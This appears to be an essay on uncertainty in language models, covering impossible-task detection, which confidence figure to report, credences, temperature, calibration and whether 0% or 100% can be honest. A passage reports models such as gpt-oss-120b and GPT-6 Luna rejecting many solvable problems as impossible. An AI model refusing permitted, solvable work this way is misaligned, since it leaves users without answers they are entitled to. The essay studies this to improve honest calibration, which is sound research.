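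Agents that plan or use tools often fail to recognise when a task is impossible with the means available. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), systems made 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks and recognised in only 32 of them that no plan could work. Systems that wrote their whole plan in advance had 22 of these successes, 13 of them on a single task in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. When systems acted step by step, most of their failures ended when they attempted an action whose conditions were not met. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carried on with tasks that their tools couldn't complete, and that open Qwen models did so more than GPT-5.5.

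### False claims of impossibility

A model that called everything impossible would score perfectly on a test made up only of impossible tasks. Researchers therefore need to include solvable tasks as well, and most models rarely call those impossible. The coding models refused 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, and the planning systems wrongly claimed that no plan existed in 1 of 1,440 attempts.

Some models are exceptions because they also reject many solvable problems. In the paired mechanics problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones. Its stated reason was always that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its 10 correct rejections don't show that it recognized the flaws. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beam problems, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 sound beam and disk problems.

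*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in preference-matching problems, some of which have no solution. Certain models that seemed good at spotting the unsolvable problems were returning an empty answer whether or not a solution existed. Some did so far more often at a problem size of 30 than at 10, which suggests that they had abandoned the calculation.

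When a model answers "there is no solution," it may only have failed to find one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, argue that models often confuse a problem that contradicts itself with one that is beyond their ability. They built unsolvable training examples by inserting contradictions into valid chains of reasoning. In their experiments, training under strict constraints made a model more reliable when these examples were included, but its ability to solve problems collapsed when they were left out.

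A forecast of exactly zero for an event that could happen, like those of the Polymarket model, is the same mistake in numerical form.

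## What an honest statement of certainty should report

Developers can train a model to state almost any confidence, so they have to decide which number it should state. Suppose a model answers a history question with a single token, to which it gave a probability of 99%. Its answers to questions of this kind are right 70% of the time, and its internal activity contains an estimate that this answer has an 85% chance of being right. If a user asks how sure the model is, there is an argument for each of the three numbers.

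### Three standards for one answer

Software can read the 99% directly. It is exactly how often the model would give the same answer again at a temperature of 1. In pretrained models that answer without reasoning, it can also be a good guide to accuracy, but here a user who relied on it would expect one wrong answer in a hundred and get thirty.

The argument for reporting 85% is based on how we judge honesty in people. Someone who feels 85% sure and says so is honest, even if they turn out to be overconfident. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that AI researchers often say they want models to report their own internal states faithfully, as well as give accurate information.

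But a sincere report of a bad estimate is still bad advice. Suppose the user gains £1 by acting on a right answer and loses £4 by acting on a wrong one. Acting is then worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A user who hears "85%" will act, and will lose an average of 50p each time. Of the three numbers, only the 70% leads to the right decision, and it is also the only one that people can check without access to the model.

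Reporting the success rate can also fall short of honesty. A model's internal activity could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones while the model states 70% confidence in every answer. If 70% of its answers are right, its ECE is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which ones. Keeling and Street quote a similar warning from earlier researchers, that calibration "is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", because a model could imitate a well-calibrated person.

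A success rate also depends on how someone groups the questions. A model might be right on 70% of history questions, 40% of questions about medieval treaties and 90% of questions with one-word answers, and a single question can belong to all three groups.

The internal estimate and the success rate conflict only while the model lacks information about its past accuracy. Given data showing that answers it rated at 85% were right 70% of the time, a sensible estimate would move to about 70%. The best target for training is therefore an accurate internal estimate and a stated certainty that matches it. Token probability is the least suitable of the three to report, because it measures how likely the model is to write a given token.

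### Whether a model has a belief to report

This target assumes that the model has an estimate. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief in claims, to language models usually mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, whereas token probabilities concern the next piece of text. So "the model is 90% confident" can't just be shorthand for a token probability.

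Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a small network to use a model's activity while it processes a statement to predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but it might not work like a belief or come in degrees. In the later experiments on Gemma, changing the activity at one token changed the confidence the model stated. That activity could represent correctness or something else, such as commitment to an answer.

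Even if credences exist, researchers may be measuring them badly. One method is to ask the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as the credence. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The share would be 98.8% at a temperature of 0.5 and 75% at a temperature of 2. A credence should depend on what the model has learned, but the user chooses the temperature, so it is unclear which of the three shares is the model's credence.

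Keeling and Street reply that we should use the temperature from training, typically 1, with no sampling cut-off. Training corrected the model's predictions at that setting, so the resulting probabilities are the model's own estimates of which token comes next. This works well for a model that has only been pretrained, but less well for a chat model. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses instead of correcting predictions, so the probabilities it produces are no longer estimates of how a text continues. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5 to bring such a model's probabilities into line with its accuracy. There is a reason to single out that value too, but it was chosen to fit the model's success rate, so it can't be independent evidence of a belief.

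A stronger reply is that temperature acts too late to affect a belief. Software divides the logits by the temperature after the network finishes its calculation, so for the same text, the internal activity is identical at every setting. If the credence is in that activity, temperature changes only how the model expresses it, much as telling a person to speak cautiously changes what they say but not what they think. This answers the objection for measurements taken inside the network, but not for the method of counting answers.

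One could also accept the objection and conclude that a model has no single belief, only tendencies to write one thing or another. Then the model can't be sincere or insincere, and its stated certainty can be judged only by the success rate.

Keeling and Street also worry about stated confidence, because software draws that number at random too. This may be a smaller problem in practice, since Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model's average stated confidence was nearly the same across a wide range of temperatures.

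Fixing the temperature still doesn't show how to turn token probabilities into a credence. Keeling and Street try several rules and reject each one:

- The credence is the probability of "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same.
- The credence is the total for all such words. The totals for yes and no then fall short of 100%, because softmax also gives some probability to "triangle" and "Basingstoke".
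- The credence is the yes total divided by the yes and no totals together. This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

They see no obvious way to combine, for example, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

### Chance in the world and doubt about it

Some outcomes are uncertain however much anyone knows. The philosopher Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* that science needs both credence, or degree of belief, and objective chance, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year. Token probabilities mix the two. A probability of 50% for the next word can reflect a coin toss in a story, a fact the model has only partly learned or a choice between two synonyms.

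*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tests cases in which the text determines the correct probabilities. In one, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

The tests covered 12 models from 2024 or earlier. Some problems involved marbles, and others described everyday situations, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The researchers told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. On both kinds of problem, every chat model did worse than a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous option.

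Irrelevant details, such as the order of the colours, affected the results. When the text mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 versions, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to pick whichever colour was more numerous. Instruction tuning seems to have made the problem worse. On the marble problems, the chat models' distributions averaged half a bit less entropy than those of the same models before tuning, and less than half the entropy implied by the marble counts.

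Whether 99.7% is a mistake depends on the task. If the question is which colour is more likely, "red" is the correct answer and should get nearly all the probability. If the model is continuing the story, as in this experiment, red should come up in about half the continuations. The error is visible only across many conversations, because red is a reasonable outcome in any one of them. The same is true of a model that recommends one restaurant to everyone in a city with hundreds of equally good ones.

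A token probability can represent a chance only when the token stands for an outcome that varies from case to case. When only one answer is right, a middling probability may indicate doubt, unless it only reflects a choice of wording. A model can also state the chance in words. In "the chance of red is 50.3%", the digits can have a token probability near 100%, because only one number is correct. This near-certainty would be about the chance, and an honest confidence in "Tommy took a red marble" would still be 50.3%.

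### Whether 0% or 100% can be honest

A well-known argument against a probability of exactly zero comes from the statistician Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of one in a million, and each new observation is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After six observations the probability is about 50%, and after nine it is 99.9%. If the claim starts at zero, it stays there, because zero times any number is zero.

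Lindley therefore proposed that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, no value should have a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Without this rule, a scientist can reason consistently and still learn nothing from the evidence. For example, someone who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from a fair coin will give the next digit a 50% chance of being one, even after 100 zeros in a row.

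*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the scale. It writes probabilities as log odds, 10·log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), measured in decibels, so that evidence can be added. Going from 50.2% to 50.3% takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence, while going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes 10, though the second change is smaller in percentage points. Certainty lies at plus or minus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can reach it. Yudkowsky notes that even a die roll might not show any of the six faces, because the die could land on its edge or be hit by a meteor.

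This shows that evidence of finite strength can't take anyone from doubt to certainty, but not that zero isn't a probability. Standard probability theory needs both 0 and 1, for example to say that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Yudkowsky accepts that some theorems would need new proofs without 0 and 1.

Some philosophers defend a broader principle called regularity, under which every possible proposition should have a credence above zero. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* names Lewis and Brian Skyrms among the principle's supporters. Skyrms's version covers everything that is logically possible. Lewis's version applies to the credences a person starts with, before any evidence, and allows a proposition X to have zero credence "only if X is the empty proposition, true at no worlds".

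Someone with zero credence in a possible claim should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay £1 if it proves true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) explains that this person can lose money on the deal but can't make any, which makes the principle appealing.

Hájek rejects regularity, though he sees many reasons to want it. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, yet a rational person can give it zero credence. A harder case is an infinitely thin dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. The line has infinitely many equally likely points, so if each had a positive probability, however small, the total would exceed 100%. Each point must therefore have a probability of zero, although the dart is sure to hit one of them.

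Lewis responded by using infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Pruss (2012) argued against this approach in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, using the sizes of infinite sets. Hájek credits Pruss with proving that, whatever numbers serve as probabilities, a large enough set of outcomes will include a possible outcome with probability zero.

Hájek acknowledges a problem with rejecting regularity. A ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly ½ would have an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, but it is plainly better to have the ticket. But *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, also by Hájek, argues that regularity conflicts with the standard theory of rational action.

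Most questions users ask a model have a finite number of answers, and for these Lindley's rule is good advice about credence. A stated confidence of 0% can still be honest, because on a scale of whole percentages anything below 0.5% rounds to 0%. Rounding doesn't justify the answer if the instructions define 0 as certainty, or if the model could have given a closer number, like the forecaster that answered 0.000 when it could have written 0.001.

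Logic and mathematics are another exception. Lindley allows them probabilities of zero and one, since an accurate calculation can settle the millionth digit of π. But a model that gets one such calculation in a thousand wrong should report 99.9% confidence in its answers, even though the digit itself could not have been different. A computer-checked proof would justify higher confidence.

A track record can't establish a probability of zero either. Suppose a model gives 299 claims a confidence of 0% and all of them are false. If such claims were true 1% of the time, all 299 would still be false about 5% of the time.

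### What people mean by "impossible"

A speaker can still honestly call something impossible, because in ordinary speech the word depends on what the speaker takes for granted. "It's impossible to reach the airport in ten minutes" assumes a car, today's traffic and no helicopter. The speaker can say this without assigning zero probability to a helicopter turning up. Similarly, players reroll a die that lands on its edge, so a seven is strictly impossible within the game, even though unusual physical events could disrupt the roll.

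Ordinary speech also allows some tolerance in words like "impossible", depending on what is at stake. If a fault affects one unit in ten million, a reply to a single customer can honestly call it impossible. The same reply could mislead a manufacturer that sells 50 million units and should expect about five faults.

A model can be both clear and accurate by including the reason an event is ruled out. An engineer who reads "Impossible, because the load is above the beam's collapse point" knows which assumption to check. A bare 0% leaves out that reason, and "very unlikely" would wrongly suggest that the design might work.

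### Is softmax an open mind?

Softmax resembles Cromwell's rule in that it keeps the probability of every option above zero. When only two tokens are possible, the gap between their logits is the log odds of one against the other, so a gap of 20 corresponds to about 87 decibels. A finite gap can't produce a probability of zero, just as finite evidence can't produce certainty.

The resemblance holds for claims about text. "The next token is 'banana'" is a proposition with a finite number of alternatives, and a model that gave it zero probability would incur an infinite loss if "banana" came next. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes a similar property in universal priors, which are all-purpose starting points for predicting data. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is also similar, because a response that starts with zero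 probability stays at zero, as a claim does under Bayes' rule.

The probability floor no longer resembles Cromwell's rule when the proposition is about something other than the text. A model can satisfy the floor and still be dogmatic, giving "No" 99.97% of the probability whatever evidence the user presents. If a model uses sparsemax, it can give "banana" zero probability, which breaks the floor, and still change its answer from "No" to "Yes" when it reads good evidence. Cromwell's rule protects the ability to learn from evidence, but a language model doesn't update by multiplying its previous token probabilities. It calculates new logits from the whole text, so a token with zero probability in one reply can have a probability of 99% in the next.

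The floor also applies where Lindley's rule permits a credence of zero. For example, softmax gives "5" a positive probability after "2 + 2 =". The size of the floor has little to do with evidence, since label smoothing sets the same floor for plausible and absurd answers.

Treating the floor as a credence raises the problem of temperature again. Suppose someone asks a model whether the moon is made of cheese, the only options are "Yes" and "No", and the logit for "Yes" is 20 below the logit for "No". At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 2 in a billion. At a temperature of 2, it has a probability of 1 in 22,000. The supposed credence has risen more than 20,000-fold without any new evidence about the moon.
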